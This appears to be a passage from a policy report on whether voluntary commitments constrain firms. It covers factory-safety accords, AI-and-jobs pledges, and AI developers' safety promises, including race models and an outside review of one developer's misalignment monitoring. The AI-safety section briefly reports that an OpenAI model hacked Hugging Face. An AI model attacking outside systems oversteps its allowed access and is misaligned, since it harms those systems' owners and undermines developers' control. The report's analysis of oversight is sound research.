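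By the end of 2018 the Accord reported that about 90% of the hazards found in its first inspections had been repaired, and the Alliance reported 93%. On this evidence, the Accord's binding contract did no better at fixing buildings than the Alliance's company-run programme. But the Accord achieved this at more than twice as many factories. Several hundred factories supplied members of both programmes, so unions were already pressing many of the Alliance's suppliers to make repairs. Both programmes also relied on the same threat, that a factory would lose its foreign customers.

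Laura Boudreau published the most rigorous evaluation in 2024. She worked with the Alliance at 84 factories, which Bangladeshi law already required to have a safety committee of workers and managers. The Alliance enforced the requirement at a randomly chosen half of the factories and left the others until later. Enforcement made factories much more likely to comply and slightly improved safety indicators, mostly at better-managed factories. Boudreau found no sign that it harmed productivity, wages or employment. Her experiment shows that buyers can make suppliers obey a law their own government does not enforce, although it did not test building repairs or compare the Alliance with the Accord.

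Neither programme covered every exporter. Roughly 1,500 other factories came under a government scheme that moved much more slowly, and a supplier could pass work to subcontractors that nobody inspected. The Alliance closed in 2018, when its five-year term ended. That same year a Bangladeshi court ordered the Accord to leave, and after appeals it handed its inspections to a new local council in 2020.

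### The codes against Ostrom's principles

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom compared communities that had kept their members from overusing shared pastures, fisheries, forests and irrigation channels, some for centuries, with others that had failed. She identified eight features that the lasting ones shared and called them design principles. In 2010, Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor Tomás reviewed 91 later studies and found good support for the principles.

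The table scores Responsible Care before certification and the distillers' ban in its last years. The scores are rough judgements, and several could be one step higher or lower.

| Ostrom's principle | Responsible Care | INPO | Distillers | Accord | Alliance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It is clear who may use the resource and where it ends | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | Partly |
| Rules suit local conditions, and costs match benefits | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | Partly |
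| Most people whom the rules affect can help change them | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Monitors answer to the users or are users themselves | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Penalties start small and grow with repeated breaches | No | Yes | No | Yes | Partly |
| Members can settle disputes quickly and cheaply | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | Partly |
| The government accepts the users' right to organise | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
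| Large systems have several layers, each with its own tasks | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Partly |

INPO meets all eight of Ostrom's design principles. Graduated penalties may matter most, because they avoid a problem with automation pacts, where ending the pact to punish one firm also hurts every firm that kept to it. In Ostrom's study, Spanish irrigation communities usually charged farmers small fines for taking water out of turn. INPO's first penalties are a poor grade and an awkward meeting. These don't hurt the other members, so nobody doubts that INPO will impose them.

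The distillers' ban fails most of the tests, yet it outlasted the average cartel by four decades. It held for as long as it benefited its members. A code can also survive because it requires little of its members. Responsible Care is more than 35 years old, and it was already well established in years when its members polluted more than similar firms outside it. A code's survival is therefore poor evidence that its members hold back.

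King and Lenox suggest another reason why a chemical association might fail where a fishing village succeeds. A village that overfishes runs out of fish, but chemical firms were protecting their reputation, which an association can improve by changing what people think while its members go on polluting. INPO's members could rely less on good publicity, since an accident would have wrecked their own plants and brought in the regulator.

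### How far can four cases take us?

Many explanations fit equally well because there are eight principles and only four codes, or five if the Accord and the Alliance are counted separately. INPO had inspectors, graded penalties, an insurer, a regulator, few members and protected prices, so we cannot tell from its success which of these it needed. Responsible Care lacked nearly all of them. The Accord and the Alliance come closest to a controlled comparison because they covered the same industry in the same country and years, but they shared some factories and measured their own results.

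The scorers also knew the outcomes, which makes it easy to find the principles in a code that worked. Forgotten codes are missing from the sample. Trade associations may have tried many small schemes that collapsed within a year and left no emissions data.

These cases are weakest as a guide to pledges about jobs. Three of the codes protected people against accidents, which are sudden, visible and bad for the whole industry. When firms replace workers with AI, the harm is spread across thousands of separate layoffs and unfilled vacancies, and customers may not blame the industry for any of them. AI developers are closer to the nuclear utilities, because a serious accident with one company's model could make people distrust them all. But AI developers compete for customers with every release, while the utilities that built INPO mostly had customers who could not switch providers.

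## What have companies promised about AI and jobs, and can anyone check it?

Since early 2025, employers have been able to sign or fund four joint commitments on AI and work. The commitments are mostly about training. One also covers consultation with workers, but none limits how many jobs a signer may replace with AI or how quickly. A few companies have made their own statements that come closer to a limit, but the wording gives them a lot of discretion.

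### What signers agree to do

More than 70 employers signed a pledge on trustworthy AI at work at a summit in Paris in February 2025, according to UNI Global Union's *Trustworthy AI pledge shows employer support for collective bargaining* (2025). Its six objectives, listed in the French Ministry of Labour's *Pledge for a Trustworthy AI in the World of Work* (2025), concern social dialogue (consultation and negotiation with workers' representatives), training, health and safety, discrimination, privacy, and sharing AI's benefits widely. Signers agree to "promote" social dialogue when they decide whether and how to use AI, "including through collective bargaining". An employer that consulted its union and then replaced half its staff would have kept this promise. UNI, an international federation of unions, welcomed the pledge as a complement to regulation, not a replacement for it.

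The signers also agreed to measure their progress. A working group was to propose indicators by September 2025, and companies could combine their first self-assessments in time for the 2026 G7 summit in France. The summit met in June, but it does not appear to have produced a combined assessment. Even a complete assessment might not have covered the replacement of workers by AI. *Aligning Sustainability Disclosure Standards with Trustworthy AI Governance*, from the Montreal research centre CIRANO, compares the pledge with figures that companies already report to investors. Those figures cover subjects such as training, working conditions and social dialogue, but the study found "critical gaps" in reporting on the risks and opportunities of AI systems themselves.

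In January 2026, 25 technology companies pledged through the World Economic Forum to support more than 120 million workers by 2030. Each company wrote its own commitment, and the Forum's *Creating Opportunities For All In The Intelligent Age* groups these commitments under access to technology, skills and routes into jobs.

Gina Raimondo, a former US commerce secretary, and Eric Holcomb, a former governor of Indiana, launched the non-profit RAISE US in June 2026. Its main partners are Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and the OpenAI Foundation. It began with over half of a planned $1 billion, and commitments had passed $735 million by late October, according to Allen (2026), in *RAISE US, new group to help steer AI-era workforce*. According to the Rockefeller Foundation's launch announcement, *Gina Raimondo and Eric Holcomb Launch RAISE US* (2026), the group asks employers to speak publicly in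 favour of helping workers into new jobs, and to help design pilot programmes that do so. The group has not disclosed how much each donor gave.

The newest commitment, the US Commerce Department's *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), dates from a G20 ministers' meeting in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 2 September. Companies that sign it agree to invest in training "on a voluntary basis" and to "seek to expand hiring opportunities". They also declare support for objectives in which G20 ministers (2026) agreed to prepare workers for "AI-driven transitions". The published compact has a blank for the signer's name and lists no signers, so outsiders can't tell which companies' conduct to compare with it.

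| Commitment | Training | Consulting workers | Hiring | Limit on jobs replaced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paris Pledge, February 2025 | Signers "foster" investment in skills | Signers "promote" social dialogue | Unbiased recruitment, no numbers | None |
| World Economic Forum, January 2026 | Each company's own targets, mostly to 2030 | None | Internships and apprenticeships at some companies | None |
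| RAISE US, June 2026 | Members pay for pilots and help design them | The head of the AFL-CIO, the main US union federation, advises the group | Pilots that move displaced workers into new roles | None |
| AI Prosperity Compact, September 2026 | Voluntary investment, no amount | None | Signers "seek to expand" it | None |

### What do the training promises add up to?

Eighteen of the 25 companies in the World Economic Forum pledge gave a number, and together the numbers come to about 122 million people. Three companies alone had already trained about 38 million of those people, nearly a third of the total, before they made the pledge. IBM had reached 16 million of the 30 million it set as a target in 2021, Cisco had reached 11.9 million of its 25 million, and Salesforce had reached more than 10 million of its 16 million.

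Most of the learners are students, jobseekers or other companies' staff, and some of the courses teach the signer's own products. For example, Celonis promises to train 902,000 people through free access to its software, and Salesforce's courses cover its AI agents. These courses may well help people find work, but they also teach customers to use what the company sells, so it gives up little profit by offering them.

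A training promise also doesn't require the company that signs it to keep its own staff. In September 2025 Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, said the company had gone from 9,000 support staff to about 5,000 because AI agents had reduced the number it needed, though it moved some of them to other jobs. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, promised to take on 1,111 interns in 2026, equal to 25% of its workforce. *Zuckerberg Rules Out More Meta Layoffs in 2026* (IANS, 2026) lists both Cloudflare and Cisco among the companies that made mass layoffs this year. A company could host 1,111 interns for a few months, dismiss as many permanent employees and still keep its promise.

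RAISE US's $735 million is a lot for a non-profit, but it is small compared with the problem. US employers named AI as a reason for 142,393 job cuts in the first eleven months of 2026. Divided among those people, the whole sum would come to about $5,200 each, and it is supposed to last several years. Most of it will pay for pilots, starting in four states, in the hope that governments copy what works. Raimondo herself called past retraining efforts "ineffective", according to The Star's *Big companies aim to ease AI transition for American workers*.

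The pilots could still matter for the layoff trap. One idea is wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who have to take a worse-paid job. If a state adopted it, displaced workers would recover more of their lost pay, which would narrow the over-automation gap without any firm having to hold back.

Donations don't change a company's incentive to replace workers. A company that has given $20 million saves as much as before when it replaces one more worker. A contribution would reduce that saving only if it rose with each job replaced. Workday and IBM, which both back RAISE US, have cited AI as a reason for deep job cuts, The Star reports. Neither had promised to avoid such cuts, so this isn't inconsistent with their support. Raimondo said that technology companies had "put aside their competition" to write big cheques. They could do so easily because giving money doesn't lose a firm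 customers to its rivals, whereas automating less might.

### What single companies have promised

On 20 May 2026 Meta laid off 10% of its workforce and moved 7,000 other employees to AI-related projects. The same day its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote to staff that "we do not expect other company-wide layoffs this year", according to Reuters' *Meta CEO tells employees he does not expect more company-wide layoffs* (2026).

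This is a forecast, so Meta could be wrong without breaking a promise. "Company-wide" excludes cuts to particular teams, and "this year" ends on 31 December. In June Zuckerberg was more careful, telling employees that he didn't want "to over promise because the world is changing". IANS reported this under a headline that wrongly described him as ruling out more layoffs.

In August it emerged that Meta had explored cutting some teams by up to 60% under a plan called Project OT, and had cancelled a second wave of layoffs when its AI agents underdelivered, according to *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months* (Stan, 2026). Internal documents described in *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026) show that employees had also rebelled. The forecast still held at the end of August, but this is weak evidence of restraint, since Meta seems to have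 stopped largely because the software couldn't do the work. If the software had worked, the memo would not have prevented a 60% cut to a few teams.

Duolingo's chief executive, Luis von Ahn, distinguished between employees and contractors. In April 2025 he told staff that the company would gradually stop using contractors for work that AI could do. After a public backlash he said that he didn't see AI replacing employees and that Duolingo was hiring at the same speed as before. Both statements fit what the company had already done. It ended its work with about a tenth of its contractors around the start of 2024, partly because of AI, and over that year its full-time staff grew from about 720 to about 830. Anyone who counted only employees would have missed the contractor cuts and thought AI was helping the company grow.

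### Why is the pace of replacement so hard to see?

Suppose a company starts the year with 10,000 employees and 2,000 contractors. During the year:

- 900 employees resign or retire and the company hires 500, leaving 400 posts empty. AI takes over the work of 300 of them. The other 100 belonged to a product line that the company closed.
- The agreements of 600 contractors run out, and AI does their work.
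- The company lays off 200 payroll clerks and blames AI, but a supplier's clerks in another country now do the payroll.

AI has taken over the work of 900 people. What outsiders see depends on what they count.

| Measure | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Layoffs that the company attributes to AI | 200 |
| Fall in the number of employees | 600 |
| Fall in employees and contractors together | 1,200 |
| People whose work AI actually took over | 900 |

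Newspapers report the layoff count, which includes none of the 900 and consists entirely of jobs that moved abroad. The fall in the number of employees is closer, but only because leaving out the contractors partly offsets including the clerks and the closed product line. Listed companies in the United States publish their number of employees once a year but seldom say how many contractors they use.

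Companies can make the largest cuts without an announcement by leaving posts unfilled. If 9% of this company's employees leave each year and it replaces none of them, its staff will shrink by 38% in five years without any dismissals. Klarna nearly halved its staff, mostly this way. Replacement is even harder to detect when a company is growing. If this company's sales rose by 10% and it had AI do all the extra work, it would avoid hiring about 1,200 people, and its headcount would not change.

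Companies also have reasons to misstate the cause. Block's shares jumped when it credited AI for its layoffs, so an executive who cut jobs because of weak sales may prefer to blame AI, though one who fears angry customers or a union may prefer to talk about restructuring. Journalists make errors too. *AI layoffs are soaring, this non-profit raised $500m to retrain workers* (The Stack, 2026) reported that 892 people a day were losing their jobs in 2026, but that figure covers layoffs at technology companies worldwide, whatever the cause. At that rate, about 157,000 people would have lost their jobs by the day RAISE US launched, which is more than US employers in every industry blamed on AI in the first eleven months of the year.

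Sometimes the company itself doesn't know whether AI replaced workers. If a team of twelve becomes a team of ten, and everyone left uses AI for a bit of everything, nobody can identify which two jobs AI replaced.

### What would a checkable promise look like?

A promise that outsiders can check needs a measure, a baseline, a period and a verifier. Here is one that a company with a large support department could make:

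*Until the end of 2028, we will reduce the paid hours behind every 1,000 support cases by no more than 5% a year from the 2026 average. We will include the hours of contractors and outside suppliers. Our auditor will publish the result each quarter.*

Counting hours across employees, contractors and suppliers means the company can't meet the limit by moving work elsewhere. Dividing those hours by cases handled separates replacement from changes in sales. Suppose the department used a million hours in 2026 to handle two million cases, or 500 hours per 1,000 cases. The limit for 2027 is 475. If the company drops to 420 while still handling two million cases, it is 110,000 hours below the limit, or about 61 full-time jobs. At 420, it would be in breach even if cases had risen to 2.6 million and the department's hours had grown by 9%. If cases fell to 1.5 million, it could cut hours by 29% and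 still keep its promise. Workers might feel cheated, so a company that wanted to reassure them would have to add a promise about layoffs.

The baseline matters because a company can make its cuts first and promise afterwards. Meta's memo came on the day of its layoffs. Company-wide layoffs for the year were 10% of the workforce counting from January, but zero counting from the day after the memo. An average over a past year is harder to manipulate than a date the company picks.

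If a pledge has an end date, outsiders can eventually judge whether the company kept it. The 90-day pledges of 2020 had end dates, so Salesforce's record is clear. Quarterly figures also reveal breaches sooner. If the auditor reports a month after each quarter ends, rivals in a pact learn of a breach within four months. With a yearly audit, it could take 15 months.

The auditor has to see payroll, contractors' invoices and supplier contracts, and check the hours-per-case figure itself. The auditors who certified chemical firms under Responsible Care checked management systems instead, and researchers found no clear benefit. Companies may object that publishing hours per case would give rivals information about their costs, but the auditor could publish only whether the company had stayed within the limit.

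The measure can't separate the effect of AI from that of other improvements, such as a simpler product that generates easier questions. It is also open to gaming, because a chatbot makes it easier to ask trivial questions, which may raise the number of cases and lower the hours per case although nobody has lost any work. Support departments already count cases, but there is no obvious equivalent for lawyers or marketing staff. A checkable limit therefore suits call centres, claims processing and other routine work much better than it suits most office jobs.

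### A contract that ties workers to cranes

Unions have negotiated limits of this kind, with penalties for breaking them. In Germany, the actors' union BFFS reached an agreement to protect its members from losing work to generative AI, according to Partnership on AI's *AI is Reshaping our Jobs*. In the United States, either side can sue in federal court over a breach of a union contract, but most contracts send disputes to an arbitrator first, and courts normally uphold the arbitrator's ruling.

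The clearest example comes from the International Longshoremen's Association, which represents dockworkers at ports from Maine to Texas. Its 2018 contract with the port employers banned fully automated terminals and equipment, meaning machinery that operates without human interaction. In June 2024 the union broke off talks on the next contract because, it said, a terminal in Mobile, Alabama, was using a gate system that processed trucks without its members. The operator said it was complying with the contract. The dockworkers struck for three days in October and ratified a new contract in February 2025. It runs until September 2030 and keeps the ban on full automation. Employers may install semi-automated cranes but must hire an additional worker for each one they add.

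Suppose a terminal installs 20 of these cranes and could run them with five people. The contract requires it to employ 20. Basic pay reaches $63 an hour by the last year, so at 2,000 hours a year the other 15 people cost about $1.9 million annually, which is all the terminal would have saved on operators' wages. It therefore has a reason to buy the cranes only if they move more containers or stack them more tightly. In the layoff model's terms, the clause removes most of the saving per task but leaves the gains in output.

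The contract is also easy to check. Anyone on the site can count the cranes, and the union learned about the gate in Mobile without an auditor. In the dispute at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, the bank said its voice bot had reduced calls, but the people answering the phones knew it hadn't. Software is harder to count than cranes, but employees generally notice when they stop receiving work they used to do.

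Competition weakens this restraint less than it would a voluntary one because the same contract covers the main container ports along the whole coast. A terminal in New Jersey can't win cargo from one in Baltimore by dismissing its crane operators. The protection is weaker in Savannah and Charleston, where state employees outside the contract have long operated most of the cranes. Shippers can also send containers through the Pacific ports, where the dockworkers' contract allows more automation, or through Canada and Mexico. Port employers argue that they need the technology to handle more cargo on crowded land. If they are right, everyone who buys imported goods pays part of the cost of the clause.

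The employers accepted these terms after a strike, so their restraint was not voluntary. It also depends on a workforce that can close the ports. Only about 6% of private-sector workers in the United States belong to a union, and few software developers or support agents do, though AI is advancing fastest in their jobs. Most of the shortfall among young people comes from employers not hiring them, and people who were never hired have no contract to enforce.

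## Do AI developers keep promises about safeguards when rivals may not?

AI developers promise to test their models before release, protect them from theft and hold back any that turn out to be too dangerous. Dockworkers can enforce their contract with employers, but the people an AI accident would hurt usually have no contract with the developer, and many aren't customers. Whether developers keep these promises therefore depends mostly on what they gain or lose by doing so.

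In some ways, restraint should be easier for AI developers than for companies in most trades. Only a few companies build the strongest models, and a bad accident at one could hurt all of them, just as an accident at one nuclear utility could have hurt the others behind INPO. Developers saw this happen in 2026, when an OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the hack set off the safety push that brought the heads of several AI companies to the White House in September.

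Being first is worth more to an AI developer than to most firms. A retailer that automates a year early gets a year of extra profit, but a developer that is a year ahead may stay ahead because its models help build the next ones. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, assumes that a lab one year ahead of two evenly matched rivals wins the main commercial prize 55% of the time, compared with a third if all three were level. A lasting lead also makes retaliation less effective, since rivals that drop their own safeguards in response can't regain the lead.

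### A race that rewards cutting corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents the best-known model of this problem. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

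Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose five teams race, μ is 2, e is 1, and nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team that cuts its safety by one percentage point raises its chance of winning by half a point, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it. But it also adds a point of disaster risk to the one race in five that it would have won anyway. With n teams, the gain and the cost balance when

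s = μ/(en)

which is 0.4 here, so the chance of disaster is 60%. The table uses the formulas in Armstrong and colleagues' paper to show how the risk changes with the number of teams, their enmity and what they know, with μ still at 2.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 44% |
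| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 45% |

More rivals make the race more dangerous because each team is less likely to win without skimping on safety. Knowing teams' capabilities also makes it more dangerous because teams learn when a risk is worth taking. A team that knows it is weak has little to lose by skimping on safety. If everyone's capability is public, the leader takes precautions only in proportion to its lead, so the race is more dangerous when it is close.

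More teams can make the race safer if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. With μ at 6 and e at 0.5, the risk of disaster falls from 2.1% with two teams to 0.5% with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team rarely beats four others.

The model doesn't capture the purpose of promises, because each team chooses its level of safety once and can't see a rival cut corners and respond. It also assumes a single winner, whereas customers of today's AI companies can switch when a better AI model comes out.

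### Could fear of a shared disaster slow the race?

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can adjust their speed at any time and see what the other does. Safety research advances at a fixed pace. When the leading firm's AI gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

Suppose two firms' profits grow by 20% a year if both race, but by 10% if both slow to the pace of safety research, which advances half as fast. Racing together is better for them only if it carries a disaster risk below about 10% a year. Fudenberg and Koh find that firms always race when the risk is low. In a middle range, racing and holding back are both equilibria, so each firm does what it expects the other to do. When the risk is high enough, mutual racing is no longer an equilibrium, and profit-seeking firms can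 slow down without outside enforcement.

Secrecy makes such promises harder to sustain. Developers use their newest models internally before releasing them, so a rival may not learn of a breach until the release. If that takes six months, a firm that secretly raced in the example would gain a lead equal to three months of full-speed work before its rival could respond. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators inside the companies to detect breaches sooner.

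This is compatible with the finding that knowledge about rivals is dangerous, because teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model use that knowledge to decide how much risk to take, while firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model use it to detect a breach in time to respond. Developers release several AI models a year, so they have time to respond to one another. But an evaluator's report that a rival is keeping its promise may also reveal that the rival is only weeks behind.

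Gan estimates how much one developer can reduce the risk of catastrophe by holding back alone. In the main scenario, three labs race through the most dangerous stage of AI development in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If all three followed the pace that is best for them jointly, the stage would take 69 months and the chance would fall to 6%. If only one did, the other two would cut the share of computing power they spend on research from 50% to 35%, and the chance would fall to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction from all three slowing down.

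The gap is wide because the labs are competing for a prize. A racing lab accepts another month's delay only if it reduces the danger 33 times as much as the labs would require if they decided together. The 33 assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe, which Gan takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and treats as the top of a range. At 25%, the multiple falls to about 7. Gan also sets the strength of the contest so that racing labs spend half their computing power on research, so the result that the contest matters most partly follows from that assumption.

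### How sixteen companies scored on their 2023 promises

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to have people attack their models in search of flaws before release, to share information about risks, and to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft.

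The July text covered only models more powerful than anything already on the market, so a company that released a model no more powerful than its rivals' best had promised nothing about it. The September version covered any model more powerful than the company's own previous best.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. Two researchers separately scored all 16 companies, using what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

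The average score was about 54%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, Google at 77% and Microsoft at 73%. Apple scored 13%. Every company reported what its models could do, which helps to sell the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had an arrangement for sharing non-public information with the government.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17% and eleven companies at zero. The detailed results list this average as 22.9%, but it can't be higher than 21% because none of the other five companies scored more than two-thirds.

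A zero means the researchers found no public evidence of action, not that the company did nothing. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, companies had not promised to publish what they did, and a careful company may keep its security measures secret. Other scores are too generous. The average for labelling AI-made images and sound was 92%, partly because companies that make neither got full marks. The researchers also gave credit for a helpful step even if the company did something else that worked against it.

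The scores don't show how much the commitments changed what companies did, because the companies might have done the same things anyway. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, a trade body for developers of the strongest models, averaged 74%, and the other ten averaged 41%. Early signers also scored higher than later ones, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments already suited the early signers' business better. Large chemical firms were likewise the most eager to join Responsible Care, and membership did not make them cleaner.

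### What did the Seoul signers deliver?

The next promises were more specific. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four joined later. They agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each framework was to set the level at which a severe risk became intolerable. The companies also promised not to develop or release any model whose risks they could not keep below that level.

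By March 2025, 12 of the 20 companies had published a framework, according to a count by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The other eight included IBM, Mistral and Samsung. Elon Musk's xAI published a draft in February and promised a revised version within three months, but took about six. In the meantime, it released Grok 4 without a safety report, then published one in August. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its safety report about three weeks later. Sixty British politicians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promise. Google described the early release as experimental.

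No other signer punished the companies that were late. Each company also sets its own threshold, so it can raise the threshold when a model gets close and still keep its promise.

Some of the frameworks did change what companies released. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent in July. The safeguards required some extra work and blocked some requests, but both products still went on sale. Following a framework would be harder for a company that could not make its model safe while a rival was selling something similar.

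### Promises that depend on what rivals do

Developers have written exceptions into their own policies for cases where rivals don't match their safeguards. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets the safeguards a model needs before release. OpenAI may now adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

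This is a conditional commitment, a promise that lapses or loosens if rivals do not do the same. Anthropic's October 2024 policy had a similar exception in a footnote. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework said that the company's adoption of the measures might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones.

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped a promise, in place since 2023, to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. It now says it will delay development if it believes both that it is leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. In return it promised regular public reports on the risks of its models, with outside review of some of them. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that it made little sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

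One reading is that these clauses disclose companies' real incentives. A company that will drop its safeguards when rivals do is better off saying so, because regulators and customers then know how much to rely on it. Conditional promises can also work better than unconditional ones, because rivals may keep their safeguards if they expect the company to retaliate by dropping its own.

The clauses can also be read as encouraging a race. A careless developer can expect its lower standards to soon become the norm, and each company decides for itself whether the condition has been met. The Seoul signers had promised to stop if they could not control a model's risks, regardless of what rivals did.

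The exception applies more often when more rivals count. If there are two, and each has a 10% chance a year of releasing a dangerous model without safeguards, there is a 19% chance that at least one will. With ten such rivals, the chance is 65%. A promise that any one of ten rivals can cancel will not last long, so these clauses suit a few leading developers much better than a market with many imitators.

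The exception also assumes that following a careless rival adds little danger. This is reasonable for misuse, because criminals who can already get help from one unguarded model gain little from a second. The assumption is much weaker for accidents. If each developer without safeguards has a 1% chance a year of losing control of a model, a second such developer raises the total risk from 1% to almost 2%. A company that worries mainly about losing control therefore has far less reason to loosen its safeguards when a rival does.

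Anthropic's condition that it must be in the lead before slowing down avoids some of these problems, since a leader can slow down without being overtaken immediately. But the leader has the most to lose from slowing down, and a company that wants to continue can find a measure on which it is behind.

### The Joint Commitment and the Paris Call

On 29 September 2026 President Trump, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, and OpenAI's president signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. It calls for each company to have controls that monitor its models, an internal team to make sure the controls work, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee to review the results. It makes each company "responsible for developing its own technology safely", according to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development*.

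Trump called the tech firms' accord to "self-police" AI development "morally binding". It has no penalties and sets no limit on speed, though its text leaves open the possibility of turning the agreed steps into law later. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, point out that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised them before, so to that extent the accord requires nothing new of them.

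Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, describes the commitment as a positive step towards self-regulation that leaves other questions open. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre on technology and society, said that only legal liability, regulation and a change in "the race dynamics" would reduce the risks. Gan's model supports part of that criticism. If audits led each lab to use 25% of its computing power for safety instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. Labs would give up some of the extra safety to go faster, raising their research share from 50% to 75%. If labs used the same share for safety but had a common limit on research, the chance would be about 4%.

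On 3 December the companies and the government's AI task force agreed on deadlines for the accord's four main goals, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The companies are to hire their auditors by 31 December and have January deadlines for control standards and board reviews, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. These deadlines make it possible to tell whether a company is late, which the Business Roundtable's statement did not. But the accord does not require companies to publish what the auditors find. Similarly, only participating companies would see the details of the White House's separate voluntary scheme for vetting models before release, Fortune (2026) reported in August.

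The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign.

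| Promise | Companies | Outside check | Limit on risk or speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White House commitments, 2023 | 16 by July 2024 | Outside testers attack models, but nobody monitors compliance | None |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | 20 | The public can read each company's framework | Each company's own threshold |
| Joint Commitment, September 2026 | 6 | An auditor for each company, with no duty to publish results | None |
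| Paris Call, November 2026 | 10 | Outside testing "where appropriate" | None |

Companies' conduct around the time of the accord gives a mixed picture of how they behave without a binding rule. The day before the signing, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that pacing its progress "includes sometimes not training a model". The halt counts as restraint if OpenAI could have released the model profitably. But the New York Times reported that week, as Duball recounts, that OpenAI had ignored staff warnings about security months before the Hugging Face hack, while executives pressed for faster testing. The halt came after the hack had given OpenAI more reason to be careful, so it may reflect the accident's effect on the company's incentives more than any promise.

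### What an outside reviewer found at Anthropic

METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report is an early test of whether outsiders can check such promises. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend, was low. METR examined the reasoning and some evidence that the public version left out.

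METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, rather than because the safeguards were good. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The unpublished examples also led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

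The review went further than the Responsible Care audits, which checked only management systems. METR judged whether Anthropic's conclusion followed from its evidence, and it published criticism that Anthropic presumably did not want. Access to unpublished material changed METR's assessment, so someone who read only the public report would have thought Anthropic's monitoring was better than it was.

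A review like this still can't make a company do anything, including delay a model. METR reviewed one company's report on one kind of risk at one moment. If the risk is low only because models are weak, the conclusion will stop holding as they improve. Openness also puts a company at a disadvantage, because the company that lets a reviewer in gets critical headlines that a rival with worse monitoring can avoid by refusing. If all six signers of the Joint Commitment let their auditors publish, customers could compare them and that disadvantage would disappear.

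### Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the clearest case of a developer accepting a loss to keep a voluntary limit, in this case on how customers may use its models. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic wanted assurances that the government would not use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on being free to use them for any lawful purpose and gave Anthropic until the end of February 2026 to agree.

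Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk, a label that usually concerns foreign adversaries. Military contractors could no longer use Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

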